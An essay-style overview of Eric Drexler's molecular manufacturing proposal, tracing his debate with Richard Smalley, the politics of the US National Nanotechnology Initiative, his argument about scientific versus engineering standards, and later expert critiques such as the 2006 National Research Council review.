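# Eric Drexler on why scientists dismissed molecular manufacturing

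## What did Drexler propose, and how was it received?

K. Eric Drexler is an American engineer who has argued since 1981 that machines a few nanometres across could make large products by guiding molecules into exact positions to react. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, about the width of a small molecule. Drexler now calls the idea atomically precise manufacturing (APM), but during most of the debate it was called molecular manufacturing, and at first "nanotechnology". He made that word famous in the 1980s, and it has since come to cover almost any work on structures of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. Nobody has built a factory that works the way he describes. In *Radical Abundance* (2013), Drexler presented the idea again for general readers and explained why he thought scientists had dismissed it.

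### The proposal

In ordinary chemistry, reacting molecules meet by chance in a liquid or gas, and chemists steer the outcome through the ingredients, temperature and solvent. Drexler proposed mechanosynthesis, in which a mechanical device holds a reactive molecule, carries it to a chosen spot on the workpiece and lets it react there. A device that builds structures this way is a molecular assembler. Drexler gave an example in Baum's *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (2003), a feature in *Chemical & Engineering News*. A tool carries a carbon atom, attached by a double bond, to a strained double bond on the workpiece, where the carbon inserts itself. The tool then twists 90 degrees, which breaks half of its own bond to the carbon, and pulls away, which breaks the other half and leaves the carbon on the workpiece.

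Larger machines then join the small parts into bigger ones. FEE's *The Reluctant Visionary* (2013), a review of *Radical Abundance*, describes the book's main illustration, a garage-sized factory that turns raw materials into a finished car in minutes. Each stage makes parts about half the size of those in the next stage and works about twice as fast. (About thirty halvings separate a metre from a nanometre.) Drexler's claims about such factories all rest on calculation. A part a million times smaller travels a millionth of the distance, so by his reckoning it can repeat its motion a million times as often, and a given mass of machinery can produce a million times as much. In *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2006), he estimated that a 10-kilogram factory could produce its own weight in goods in hours or less, with raw materials as the main cost.

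The idea developed over four publications, and much of the later dispute comes from people arguing about different ones. According to the historian McCray's *Will Small be Beautiful?* (2005), Drexler argued in his 1981 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that chemists who could design protein molecules could make molecular machines from them, then use those to build a second generation of machines able to work to "complex atomic specifications".

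Drexler wrote *Engines of Creation* (1986) for the public, about where the technology could lead. He described assemblers that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves, and predicted that they would lead to clean production, something close to immortality and the settlement of the solar system. One chapter, "Engines of Destruction", dealt with the dangers. *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his MIT doctorate, set out the physics and the equations. By then he had concluded that tiny self-replicating machines were needlessly complex and inefficient, so he replaced them with a desktop factory with fixed machinery. In *Radical Abundance*, he explained what had gone wrong and gave the idea a new name. He told the University of Groningen in September 2013 that "nanotechnology" had been "too broad and flexible".

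Drexler argues that scientists judged an engineering proposal as if it were a scientific claim, and that research towards it went unfunded as a result. He had already made part of this argument to the chemist Richard Smalley in 2003, when he wrote that molecular manufacturing was a systems engineering goal, which would need a coordinated effort to design parts that work together and could not be reached through a collection of separate science projects. In his 2013 book, according to The Space Review's summary, he argues that confusion over the meaning of "nanotechnology" kept engineering methods out of the field, so no roadmap could emerge.

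### How nanotechnology became a government programme

Scientists were divided about Drexler well before any government funding was at stake. McCray cites a 1991 article in *Science* that called him "the apostle of nanotechnology" and quoted a critic who preferred the word "nanoreligion". Politicians were more receptive. In June 1992 Senator Al Gore invited Drexler to a hearing on technologies for a sustainable world and was very enthusiastic about the idea of manufacturing with molecule-by-molecule control.

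The government's nanotechnology programme eventually came from Mihail Roco, a mechanical engineer at the National Science Foundation, rather than from Drexler. Roco had helped to start a small scheme there for research on nano-sized particles, worth about $3 million in 1991. From 1997 he organised workshops and an interagency group, and in March 1999 he took the White House a plan for an initiative costing some $500 million a year. McCray describes him as determined to strip the field of its exaggerated claims, but the government promoted the initiative in less restrained terms. Neal Lane, later President Clinton's science adviser, told a House subcommittee in 1998 about manufactured objects that might repair themselves, an image McCray traces directly to Drexler. The government's brochure for the public, written by the science writer Amato (1999), was titled *Nanotechnology: Shaping the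 World Atom by Atom*.

Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) at the California Institute of Technology on 21 January 2000. The supporting report, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2000), went to Congress in February with a request to raise spending from $270 million to $495 million. Congress approved about $465 million. The promised breakthroughs included making products "from the bottom-up", out of atoms and molecules, with less material and less pollution, which was much the same as what Drexler had been promising since 1986.

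The council's definition of nanotechnology opened in similar terms, saying that the field was essentially about building large structures by working "atom by atom". But the next sentence introduced the range of 1 to 100 nanometres, and the rest concerned the unusual properties that materials show at that size. A few paragraphs later, the council explained that bottom-up construction should ideally use self-assembly, in which molecules come together unaided. Drexler's machines instead put each molecule where the design requires it. So from the start, the council used his vocabulary in its official text without committing anyone to his method.

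Definitions of nanotechnology then began to put size first. One dated 12 June 2000, which the NIH Bioengineering Consortium (2000) posted for medical researchers, begins with research "at the atomic, molecular, or macromolecular levels" in the range of 1 to 100 nanometres, then mentions structures with novel properties. The initiative's implementation plan of that year kept the older wording, according to an extract in the University of Delaware's *Definition of Nanotechnology* (2000), so both versions were in use for a time. By the time of the National Academies' *A Matter of Size* (2006), an outside review of the initiative, the official definition had three parts, with size first and the ability to control matter at the atomic scale last. A later version dropped the third part. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, complained in *A better nanotechnology definition* that the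 initiative had given up.

According to a review at Mal Warwick on Books, the book says that after Congress had defined the field, the programme's managers rewrote the terms to rule out any mention of atoms or molecules. As the review puts it, this account does not fit the record. The definition already included the size range in February 2000, before Congress had voted any money, and atoms and molecules stayed in the working definition for years. The emphasis did change, and defining the field by size let in a great deal of existing chemistry and materials science. A change in definition also explains part of the apparent growth in the government's nanotechnology spending, from $116 million in 1997 to $270 million in 2000. The 1997 figure counted only work that made or used nanostructures, while the 2000 figure also included work that observed things at that scale.

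### Smalley's objections

Smalley, of Rice University, had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a football-shaped carbon molecule, and he was among the initiative's most effective advocates before Congress. He believed that frightening talk about nanotechnology threatened public support for it. In April 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy had warned in *Wired* that self-replicating machines might run out of control and destroy whole ecosystems, a scenario known as "grey goo", and had called for a halt to research.

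Smalley replied in the September 2001 issue of *Scientific American*, which also carried Drexler's article *Machine-Phase Nanotechnology* (2001), that such machines could not exist. He first argued that a single assembler placing atoms one at a time would need millions of years to make a useful amount of anything, so the scheme depended on assemblers that copy themselves. He then argued that no assembler could do the chemistry. In a reaction, every atom near the new bond affects every other, so a machine in full control would need a separate manipulator for each atom. The manipulators are also made of atoms, and that many would not fit in a space a nanometre wide. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. He called the second problem "sticky fingers", because the atom being moved would bond to the manipulator, which often could not release it in the right place.

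Drexler and several colleagues replied the same year. They wrote that many reactions involve only two partners, and that a machine can fix one to a surface and hold the other on a single tip. They accepted that stickiness would hinder some reactions but denied that it would hinder all of them. Their main example was the ribosome, the structure in living cells that builds proteins by joining amino acids in a set order. They argued that the ribosome could not work if fat and sticky fingers were fundamental obstacles.

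*Chemical & Engineering News* printed the rest of the argument as four letters on 1 December 2003. In his first letter, Drexler accused Smalley of attacking a straw man. He wrote that he had always proposed positioning reactive molecules, never manipulating individual atoms, and that assemblers, "like enzymes and ribosomes", neither had nor needed what he called "Smalley fingers".

Smalley apologised for any offence, said that *Engines of Creation* had started his own interest in the field, and welcomed the agreement that fingers would not work. He then extended the objection to molecules, since a reactive molecule also has many atoms to control. He also took up Drexler's mention of enzymes, the proteins that speed up and direct reactions in cells. He agreed that an assembler using something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but asked where the enzymes would come from and how the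 machine would replace damaged ones. Enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, he argued, so they cannot make anything unstable in water. Living things produce no steel, aluminium or silicon crystals. A machine that worked without water, he said, would need chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries", and he asked Drexler to describe it.

Drexler had cited enzymes as proof that precise chemistry needs no fingers, and Smalley thought he was proposing them as a component. In his second letter, Drexler clarified that a nanofactory contains no enzymes, living cells or roaming nanobots. He also answered the question about dry chemistry in general terms. Conveyors and positioning devices bring reactants together, as solvent and thermal motion do in a flask. Chemical groups fixed next to the reaction site can reproduce the helpful effects of a solvent or catalyst. Holding two reactants in the best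 alignment lets them collide more than a trillion times a second until they react, and it keeps them away from molecules that would give the wrong product. For well-chosen reactants, Drexler expected about a million steps a second, as reliable as the switching in a computer. He referred Smalley to *Nanosystems* for the supporting analysis.

Smalley was not persuaded. He replied that pushing two molecules together produces a reaction, but usually not the one you want, because the atoms must follow a particular path through a space of many dimensions and a robot arm controls only a few of them. Steering the atoms takes a large, carefully shaped group of other atoms, something very like an enzyme, and that brings back the need for a liquid. He granted that some reactions might work by position alone, but thought they would make "a very, very short list". He ended by describing a talk he had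 given to some 700 schoolchildren near Houston. Nearly half of the essays he had read beforehand treated self-replicating nanobots as possible, and he told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children".

By the end of the exchange, Drexler and Smalley were no longer arguing about fingers. The open question was how many useful reactions a machine can control by position, without a liquid or an enzyme's elaborate surroundings. Smalley gave no reason for his low estimate beyond the general difficulty of chemistry, and Drexler named no set of reactions in his letters that would be sufficient to build a factory. In 2006 Drexler wrote that the exchange had shown that Smalley refuted only absurd ideas from the popular press. Drexler was too generous to himself, since Smalley's claim that few reactions would work was aimed at mechanosynthesis itself.

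### The 2003 Act

Two days after the letters appeared, President George W. Bush signed the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003). It authorised about $3.7 billion for five agencies for fiscal years 2005 to 2008. The act defines nanotechnology, without a size limit, as the science and technology needed to "understand, measure, manipulate, and manufacture at the atomic, molecular, and supramolecular levels". This definition is closer to Drexler's sense of the term than the agencies' working definition was.

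Congress also ordered a one-time study from the National Research Council, which advises the government, to determine "the technical feasibility of molecular self-assembly" for making materials and devices. According to Adam Keiper, writing in The New Atlantis in 2004, an earlier version of the bill had instead included an assessment of "molecular manufacturing", with a timeline and a research agenda if the idea proved sound. The wording changed very late. Keiper reports that an official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, the trade body for companies already in the field, had told a journalist that the alliance approached Senator John McCain's staff to have the study removed. The alliance's president meanwhile mocked the suggestion of a "devious cabal". Keiper was openly on Drexler's side, but his complaint about the substitution is hard to fault, because chemists had already achieved molecular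 self-assembly and there was little left for a feasibility study to settle.

The next clause of the Act makes the result odder. It orders a second study, on responsible development, and the first item on its list is "self-replicating nanoscale machines or devices". Congress thus wanted advice on safeguards for Drexler's most alarming machines and had dropped the question of whether his kind of manufacturing could work. (The council's committee examined his proposal anyway, in its 2006 review.)

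### The dispute over the history

Drexler's preface to *Engines of Creation 2.0* gives his own version of these years. Researchers who already worked on small particles, coatings and fibres found that interest in their work multiplied once they called it nanotechnology. But the public had come to associate the word with nanobots that would eat the world. The newly named nanotechnologists could not deliver what people hoped for and did not want to be blamed for what people feared, so they declared all of these ideas nonsense, including his technical work. Molecular manufacturing became "a taboo subject for a decade" in the United States, and the founders of the NNI took care to "invite not one speaker, spend not one dime" on it. He traces the trouble to a misreading of *Engines*. That understates the book's role, since by his own account it had described assemblers that build more machines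 like themselves.

Keiper told a similar story in the *Wall Street Journal* for the fiftieth anniversary of a 1959 lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman, which many people treat as the founding of nanotechnology. In the passage he reprinted at The New Atlantis, he wrote that no federal research money had gone to the kind of nanotechnology that Drexler proposed, not even to basic exploratory experiments. He also held that Congress had Drexler's version in mind when it voted the funds. He had some evidence for this, since one congressman spoke in the House debate of November 2003 of moving "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication".

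In *Feynman, Drexler, and the National Nanotechnology Initiative*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, the British physicist Richard Jones objected to a fable popular with Drexler's followers. In it, Feynman had the vision, Drexler spread it, the government paid for it, and chemists and materials scientists then hijacked the money. Jones called this "misleading at almost every point". He argued that Feynman's lecture held a loose set of ideas about control on a small scale, not a single vision. Some of those ideas had already changed the world through microelectronics and solid-state lasers, while chemistry with a microscope tip had so far proved harder and less useful than people expected. Jones also thought the fable gave Drexler too little credit, because his early work drew heavily on the machinery of living cells, which Feynman had barely touched on. He believed Drexler had taken the wrong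 lessons from that machinery but considered the work original. Finally, he found the story parochial, since he estimated that only a quarter to a third of the world's nanotechnology was going on in the United States. China, Korea and Japan had taken a leading part, and he argued that the American schism did not matter there.

Keiper's reply was short and friendly. He wrote that he would "still quibble" about the NNI, but he agreed that emphasizing Feynman could hide Drexler's originality, and he did not think he and Drexler disagreed much.

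McCray's history supports Jones in the dispute over the word "hijacked". Roco's plan grew out of a programme on nanoparticles, and he designed it for the researchers who later received the money, so there was no Drexlerian programme for them to take over. They did borrow Drexler's promises to sell the plan. But Jones barely answers Keiper's point about the money, saying only that the NNI had no doubt paid for some of the work with microscope tips. The exclusion was not permanent. The Foresight Institute's *A brief history of nanotechnology* mentions later efforts by an office of the US Department of Energy to promote atomically precise manufacturing.

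The foreign share of the work is a bigger problem for Drexler, who called the confusion "U.S.-centered". If Jones's estimate is roughly right, officials in Washington had no control over at least two-thirds of the world's nanotechnology. Yet nobody outside the United States built a nanofactory either. American opinion may have influenced research abroad, but neither Drexler's preface nor Keiper's articles offer evidence that it did.

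## Why does Drexler say scientists used the wrong standards?

Drexler attributes the rejection only partly to politics and public fear. In chapters 7 to 9 of *Radical Abundance*, he describes another cause, which could operate in any country. He argues that scientists and engineers ask opposite questions about the same physical facts, so a scientist who judges a design by the habits of science will see hopeless ignorance in what an engineer considers ordinary work.

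### Inquiry and design

Drexler first contrasts the direction in which information flows in science and engineering. In extracts reprinted in Farnam Street's *The Difference Between Science And Engineering*, he says that scientists observe physical things, such as grazing herds or galaxies, write concrete descriptions of them, and build general theories from those descriptions. Engineers work in the opposite direction. They begin with an abstract concept of a system, develop it into detailed descriptions, and use tools to make objects that match. Drexler acknowledges that the two mix in practice, and that physicists had to do engineering on a grand scale to build the Large Hadron Collider. But he argues that science and engineering still have different purposes, and that a good result must pass different tests in each.

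He also explains the difference in logical terms, in a passage quoted in Goodreads' *Radical Abundance Quotes*. A universal theory is a claim about all physical systems, so one counterexample, such as a failed prediction, can disprove it even if it has passed every earlier test. A design is a claim that at least one system of a certain kind can exist, so one working example proves it. For example, one working rocket shows that rockets can work, however many others have exploded.

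Having several alternatives also creates confusion in science but gives engineers more options. If biologists have three theories about an elephant's ancestry, at least two are wrong, and a fourth only adds to the confusion. If car engineers have three viable suspension designs, all three will presumably work, and a fourth adds choice. Unspecified details are also a bigger problem for a theory than for a design. A theory that can be adjusted to fit any data predicts nothing, but a design with a million unspecified parameters is only unfinished. The parts of the Saturn V moon rocket fitted together because engineers could adjust each one to suit its role.

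Drexler then discusses things that scientists know they cannot predict well, such as the weather, how molecules pack into a crystal and how some proteins fold. As Farnam Street quotes him, these all result from spontaneous processes, and none has "the essential features of engineering design". An engineer chooses parts whose behaviour is well understood, keeps them in separate modules and avoids parts that are hard to predict. This difference matters for molecular manufacturing because a chemist's experience of molecules moving freely in a liquid may be a poor guide to a machine built to prevent that movement. But the argument depends on there being enough parts with predictable behaviour, which is roughly the point at which Drexler's debate with Smalley had stopped in 2003.

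The last contrast is in how work is organised. Independent groups with different ideas make discoveries, but they will never build a passenger jet, because its parts have to fit together. Drexler's examples are the Human Genome Project, which succeeded through almost independent work, and the Apollo programme, which needed the tightest coordination ever attempted. He had already made this point about molecular manufacturing in his letters to Smalley.

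Drexler's picture of science is too tidy. One reader at Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, objected that a failed prediction is more likely to show lax experimental standards than a false theory. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory, looked for another planet and found Neptune. Another reader had found that mathematically minded scientists were happy to use imprecise knowledge, while engineers would not move on until they were certain of the previous step. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that attitudes to uncertainty vary within both professions. Drexler's main point still holds if he makes the weaker claim that a theory has to fit the facts while a design only has to be good enough.

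### Margins and alternatives

The post *Is this a science problem, or an engineering problem?* quotes Drexler's blog on how the standards of science and engineering differ. Scientists look for a theory that exactly fits every measurement, while engineers look for a system whose properties "equal or exceed" the required values.

A design margin can make up for imperfect knowledge. In the book's example, predictions might be wrong by as much as 10 percent for reasons nobody understands. That error is a puzzle for a scientist, but an engineer can allow for it by adding a 50 percent margin. Suppose a bracket must hold 100 kilograms and the engineer gives it a calculated strength of 150. If the calculation overestimated the strength by 10 percent, the bracket really holds about 136 kilograms, still more than enough. It fails only if the calculated strength is more than one and a half times the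 true strength.

Such a margin covers errors in quantities, but not parts that behave in unexpected ways, such as a molecule that reacts at the wrong site. In *Nanosystems*, Drexler tried to quantify these mishaps too, with a chapter on placement errors, broken bonds and radiation damage, but he could do this only for the ones he had thought of.

The value of alternative designs also depends on what they have in common, since a shared flaw could make them all fail. Suppose, for illustration, that three designs each have an even chance of working, and that these chances are independent. The chance that all three fail is ½ × ½ × ½, or 12.5 percent, so the chance that at least one works is 87.5 percent. Rival theories differ from designs because at most one can be true, so a new rival usually makes each of the others less likely.

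Suppose that all three designs also depend on one assumption, which has an even chance of being true. A single design then has a 25 percent chance of working, and the chance that at least one of the three works is about 44 percent. Even with a hundred designs, that chance could not exceed 50 percent. In *Nanosystems* Drexler compared several ways of building diamond, including step-by-step reactions, strands and larger clusters. Having several methods gives some protection if one sequence of reactions fails, but all of them would fail if reactive molecules turned out to be unmanageable without a liquid or an enzyme around them.

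Big systems have a further problem, because every essential part has to work. If a machine needs ten subsystems and each independently has an 87.5 percent chance of working, the whole machine has about a 26 percent chance. If each has a 99 percent chance, the machine has about a 90 percent chance. The case for a nanofactory therefore requires very high confidence in each part, which a general preference for options over unique answers cannot provide.

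### Exploratory engineering

Drexler calls his method exploratory engineering. In 1992 he described it in an appendix to *Nanosystems* as "theoretical applied science". The 2013 book gives three rules for it: explore kinds of systems that current tools can't build, ask only questions that current science can answer, and think like an engineer. Unlike ordinary engineering, exploratory engineering produces knowledge about what objects are possible rather than the objects themselves.

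The second rule matters most. In *Theoretical Applied Science* (1994), the computer scientist Nick Szabo explained it with examples of what it excludes. It rules out wormholes because the physics is too new, and a dramatic improvement in long-range weather forecasting because that would first require a scientific discovery. The appendix to *Nanosystems* is stricter and rejects any device that needs a material stronger than those already known or described by accepted physical models.

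According to the appendix, such work aims to find "lower bounds" on what physically possible devices could do. A lower bound means that a device can do at least this well, though a better design may do much more. Exploratory engineers can therefore use very generous margins, because their designs have no competitors and only need to support a confident conclusion. A company cannot make every part twice as heavy as necessary, because its product has to be competitive.

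### What Tsiolkovsky showed

The book's model case is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher who worked out the theory of space rockets decades before anyone could build one. "He didn't develop rockets; instead, he developed the rocket equation", Drexler writes in a passage on Goodreads. In *The Once & Future Nano King*, the historian McCray (2013) also likens Drexler's method to the work of Tsiolkovsky and other early space pioneers.

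Tsiolkovsky's *Exploration of the Universe with Reaction Machines* (1903) begins by ruling out the alternatives. A balloon could carry instruments to about 27 kilometres. A cannon as tall as the Eiffel Tower could in principle fire a shell to 300 kilometres, but everything inside would weigh about a thousand times its normal weight during the launch. A rocket can accelerate gently for much longer. Each bit of gas it expels pushes it forward a little, and the same amount of gas has more effect as the rocket gets lighter. Adding up these pushes gives the rocket equation:

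v = u × ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here v is the rocket's final speed in empty space, without gravity, u is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ is the mass with fuel, m₁ is the mass without it, and ln is the natural logarithm. Tsiolkovsky calculated an ideal exhaust speed of 5,700 metres a second for liquid hydrogen and oxygen. If propellant makes up 80 percent of the rocket's mass, m₀ is five times m₁ and the final speed is about 9,200 metres a second. A low orbit requires about 7,900 metres a second, so he had good reason to think chemical fuel could carry people into space.

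His exhaust speed was too high because he assumed that all the energy of combustion would go into moving the gas. Real hydrogen engines reach an exhaust speed of about 4,500 metres a second. At that exhaust speed, the same rocket would reach about 7,200 metres a second, too slow for orbit even before air resistance and gravity slow it down. According to the Soviet historian Sokolsky (1971), later calculations showed that a single-stage chemical rocket with a feasible share of propellant could not reach orbital speed, and scientists kept looking for other energy sources, including nuclear and electrical power.

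The solution was a rocket that drops its empty stages. If each of two stages burns two-thirds of the rocket's mass at ignition, the equation gives about 4,900 metres a second per stage at the realistic exhaust speed, or 9,900 altogether. Fourmilab's review of the book credits Tsiolkovsky with a multistage rocket by 1903, which is too early. His 1903 article describes a single rocket, Sokolsky dates Tsiolkovsky's multistage proposals to 1926–1929, and the contents of Tsiolkovsky's *Selected Works* (2006) place "Cosmic Rocket Trains", his name for the idea, in 1929. Drexler's passage, as quoted on Goodreads, credits him only with the equation and with showing that liquid fuels would perform best.

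A sceptic in 1903 who recalculated the exhaust speed could have shown that the rocket would not reach orbit, but would have been wrong to conclude that no rocket could. Drexler warns against exactly this mistake. However, the rocket was a careful exploratory design by the man Drexler holds up as a master, and it still left too little margin for its main uncertainty.

Even a perfect version of the analysis would have left out most of what a government or investor needs to know. The rocket equation contains only speeds and masses, so nobody can use it to work out how much an engine will cost to develop, when anyone will build it or what they should build first. Tsiolkovsky wrote that he had not "attempted to solve the practical problems". The first satellite reached orbit 54 years after his article. The article had little influence outside Russia because nobody translated it until much later,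 so the American Robert Goddard had to repeat much of the work.

Drexler estimates that APM would cost about twenty cents per kilogram of product, after an adjustment for lighter materials. But that mainly covers raw materials and energy once the factories exist, and leaves out the cost of developing them. In a 2013 opinion piece for the Oxford Martin School, Drexler compared APM with early spaceflight and accepted that the path "will not be short", but wrote that the greatest challenges were "institutional and informational" rather than technical or scientific. An analysis like Tsiolkovsky's cannot support that claim, because it can show that a technology is possible, but ranking the obstacles to developing it takes a different kind of evidence.

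### Who can accept an untested result?

In 2004, Chris Phoenix used this contrast to make an argument about institutions. He was research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a group that favoured serious study of Drexler's ideas. His paper *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology* says that supporters had spent two decades asking scientists either to criticise the work or to accept it, which he called "half an error". Scientists can look for mistakes in a calculation, but even if they find none, the norms of science don't allow them to accept an untested result. Engineers won't endorse it either until someone has proved the design.

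Phoenix thought that a scientist who finds no specific error should say "I don't know" and let engineers try. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, two of Drexler's allies, made a related complaint in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004). They argued that the existing way of evaluating research works well for specific questions but is much less effective at producing proposals for whole systems.

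This is the most useful form of Drexler's argument because it explains how honest reviewers could block sound work without conspiring or panicking. But it explains less than Phoenix wanted. Scientists often fund experiments on unproven ideas, and their norms allow them to fund a test of a result they cannot yet accept. Phoenix's argument also holds only against people who said that molecular manufacturing *cannot* work. A reviewer who thinks it is less promising than other proposals does not need to have found an error.

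### Space colonies and the problem of failure

Tsiolkovsky is an example selected from the successes, and judging how far to trust exploratory engineering requires counting the failures too. One possible failure comes from Drexler's own career. In the 1970s, according to The Space Review, he was an early supporter of the physicist Gerard O'Neill's plans for space colonies and gave papers at O'Neill's conferences on manufacturing in space. O'Neill's case also rested on known physics, but nobody has built a colony. McCray (2012) treats such schemes as "past futures" that achieved "notoriety, if not success".

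In 1994, Szabo put space colonies and molecular gears in the same class, and he meant it as praise. He argued that the method shows what is possible but doesn't predict what will happen, and that both ideas were impractical for the engineers of the day. He also repeated a warning about the "product desert", the period between present technology and a distant goal when there may be nothing to sell. He proposed adding speculative business plans to the physics, and had written one himself for mining gold on Mars. Rockets got through this period because armies wanted missiles. Space colonies still have no comparable intermediate product, although their physics is as sound as before.

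So under Drexler's rules, a design has not failed just because no one has ever built it. A particular design fails if an error exceeds its margin or the science behind it is wrong, but a whole class of designs fails only if someone finds a limit that applies to all of them, as the second law of thermodynamics does to perpetual motion machines. Without such a limit, a supporter can always propose another version. Drexler is right that one success can vindicate a concept after any number of failures, but the same rule also lets supporters keep defending a concept that will never succeed.

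Drexler's argument from a single working example has a related weakness. Until somebody builds the machine, the example exists only on paper, and calling it a working example means claiming that every essential part will do its job and that nothing overlooked will stop it. That is a universal claim, so looking for a counterexample is the right way to test it. Living cells do not provide the missing working example. In Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, Richard Jones accepts that cells prove some form of advanced nanotechnology is possible, but their design principles are quite different from those of Drexler's scaled-down mechanical engineering.

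A fair test would examine the steps on which the whole design depends, using the speed and reliability that Drexler predicted to Smalley in 2003 as targets. If chemists tried the most promising reactions and their substitutes, and all fell far short of what a factory needs, the design would have failed by an engineer's standards as well as a scientist's.

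## Were the scientists wrong?

The closest thing to a neutral verdict on Drexler's proposal appeared in 2006, in a review of the nanotechnology programme. Congress had ordered the review in 2003, and the National Academies appointed a committee of 23 people to carry it out. A materials scientist and a surface physicist led the committee, whose members came from universities, industry, law and medicine.

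### The 2006 review

According to *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter of the National Research Council's review, the committee held a workshop of experts in February 2005 and had little trouble with Congress's question about molecular self-assembly. Manufacturers already used self-assembly to make membranes and simple medical sensors. So the committee also chose to consider the harder question of whether a manufacturing system could build complex products out of molecules with molecular precision.

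The committee argued that simple self-assembly could not do this because it has no way to correct errors. If each part joins wrongly once in a thousand times, a product with a thousand parts comes out perfect about 37 percent of the time, and one with ten thousand parts almost never does. Factories and living cells avoid this problem by restricting how parts can move and removing bad ones along the way. Restricting movement is also the basis of Drexler's method.

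The committee named no error in Drexler's own designs. It said that the technical arguments used accepted scientific knowledge, and it compared them with Tsiolkovsky's 1903 work on rockets. But it found feasibility hard to judge because many of the key ideas had not been demonstrated experimentally. It concluded that four properties of such factories "cannot be reliably predicted at this time": the range of reactions they could carry out, their error rates, speed and energy efficiency. The best route to building them could not be predicted either.

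The committee found Drexler's science sound and called for experiments, but a summary limited to those points favours him by omission. It leaves out the four unknowns that together determine whether a nanofactory would be useful, and the committee's remark that the arguments "do not yet constitute a research strategy". It also leaves out that the chapter's comparison with Tsiolkovsky was accompanied by one to space elevators made of hypothetical materials.

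The National Research Council was also fairly vague in its call for experiments and did not name a reaction to test. It suggested finding research directions that biochemists were not already pursuing, defining some basic experimental steps, and outlining "proof-of-principle" studies that would have immediate value. It also recommended funding investigators who could produce experimental demonstrations linked to the abstract models.

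Drexler has some grounds for complaint, because the committee asked what such systems could eventually attain, while his method gives only a lower bound on their performance. We can judge whether an error rate of one in a million is achievable without knowing the best possible rate. But even a lower bound depends on how particular molecules react, and in 2006 there were almost no measurements to check it against.

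### Soft machines and hard ones

Drexler's most persuasive argument is that living cells are full of molecular machines. Richard Jones agrees that they are, but thinks this is evidence against Drexler's approach. In *The future of nanotechnology* (Physics World, 2004), he argued that for an object a few nanometres across in water, inertia hardly matters, surfaces stick together strongly, and colliding water molecules constantly shake it. Evolution has had billions of years to exploit these conditions, but rigid gears and bearings would have to work despite them.

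At a public debate in Nottingham in August 2005, which Scott, Jones and Moriarty (2005), in *Nanotechnology*, published as a transcript, Jones put the difference in terms of equations. Conventional machinery follows Newton's law, force equals mass times acceleration. A molecular machine in water follows the Langevin equation, which adds two terms:

m × a = F − γ × v + R

Here F is the applied force, γ × v is a drag that grows with speed v, and R is the random push from the surrounding molecules. For a protein, drag and random pushes matter far more than mass. Muscle works because random collisions with water make its molecules change shape. ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the cell's main fuel, converts energy at above 95 percent efficiency. There is also evidence that proteins need to flex to work. In a post that appears with *The future of nanotechnology; Drexler and Jones exchange letters*,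 Jones noted that when researchers cool a protein, it stops working at the temperature where its slow vibrations stop.

Drexler replied in a letter to *Physics World* that Jones had criticised an artist's picture of a nanosubmarine and ignored the analysis in *Nanosystems*, which has chapters on thermal motion and friction. He agreed that biology was a good model for the early stages, but expected later machines to be as different from it as a jet aircraft is from a bird. Jones answered that nobody who had read *Nanosystems* could think Drexler was unaware of these problems. He objected that Drexler tried to engineer around them, while cells turn them to advantage, and wrote that experiment would decide the matter.

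John Storrs Hall, who designed molecular machinery at the company Nanorex, defended Drexler's side at Nottingham. He pointed out that ATP synthase has a rotating shaft and a motor, and that bacteria have propellers, while no larger animal has wheels. He thought this suggested that the nanoscale favours mechanical engineering. He also argued that people are not clever enough to design anything as complicated as a cell, but can design gears and bearings, even if these are harder to build.

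Jones weakened his own objection by limiting it to water at room temperature. He said that the design constraints would be different in a vacuum close to absolute zero, and Drexler's factories are meant to be dry and sealed. So Jones showed that cells are poor evidence for rigid machines, but not that rigid machines fail. His better argument was that a sealed factory still has to take in raw materials, and one stray molecule between two moving surfaces can set off uncontrolled reactions. David Forrest, president of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, answered with a design from *Nanosystems*, a rotor whose pockets fit only the wanted molecule and carry it inside. He accepted that nobody could yet keep contamination out, and said that it would become possible once machines could build with atomic precision, which leaves open how to build the first such machine.

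### The missing chemistry

Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, specialises in moving atoms with scanning probe microscopes, whose extremely fine tips can image a surface and push or pick up single atoms. Introducing the transcript in *Nanotechnology*, Moriarty (2005) called computer-controlled chemistry with single molecules an "inspiring yet demonstrably valid concept". But he thought *Nanosystems* lacked the detailed chemistry for particular materials, which he likened to the lowest-level instructions in a computer.

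One of Moriarty's concerns was that atoms on many surfaces rearrange when their bonds are broken, so a part may not stay where the machine puts it. Diamond covered with hydrogen avoids this, which is why *Nanosystems* relies on it heavily. Moriarty concluded that the method might work for a few well-chosen materials, but that claims about building virtually anything were "fundamentally flawed".

At the debate, Forrest offered a 1999 experiment at Cornell University as proof that positional assembly works. The researchers had picked up a carbon monoxide molecule with a microscope tip and bonded it to an iron atom. Moriarty replied that they had done this with an electric current, at 13 degrees above absolute zero. Nobody had carried out the most basic step in Drexler's scheme, mechanically pulling one hydrogen atom off a diamond surface. Moriarty knew that a Japanese group had removed single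 silicon atoms mechanically, but he wanted to see it done on a surface covered with hydrogen.

Hall had said that the work so far had met no "showstopper", meaning proof that something cannot be done. The physicist Peter Feibelman said, "The problem is that there are no showstarters". He had also asked how far anyone could trust the simulations, since the formulas for the forces between atoms were usually terrible unless somebody had checked them against experiments. Hall largely agreed and said he was developing better formulas. Forrest cited simulations in which the hydrogen reaction worked but conceded that the laboratory work had not yet been done.

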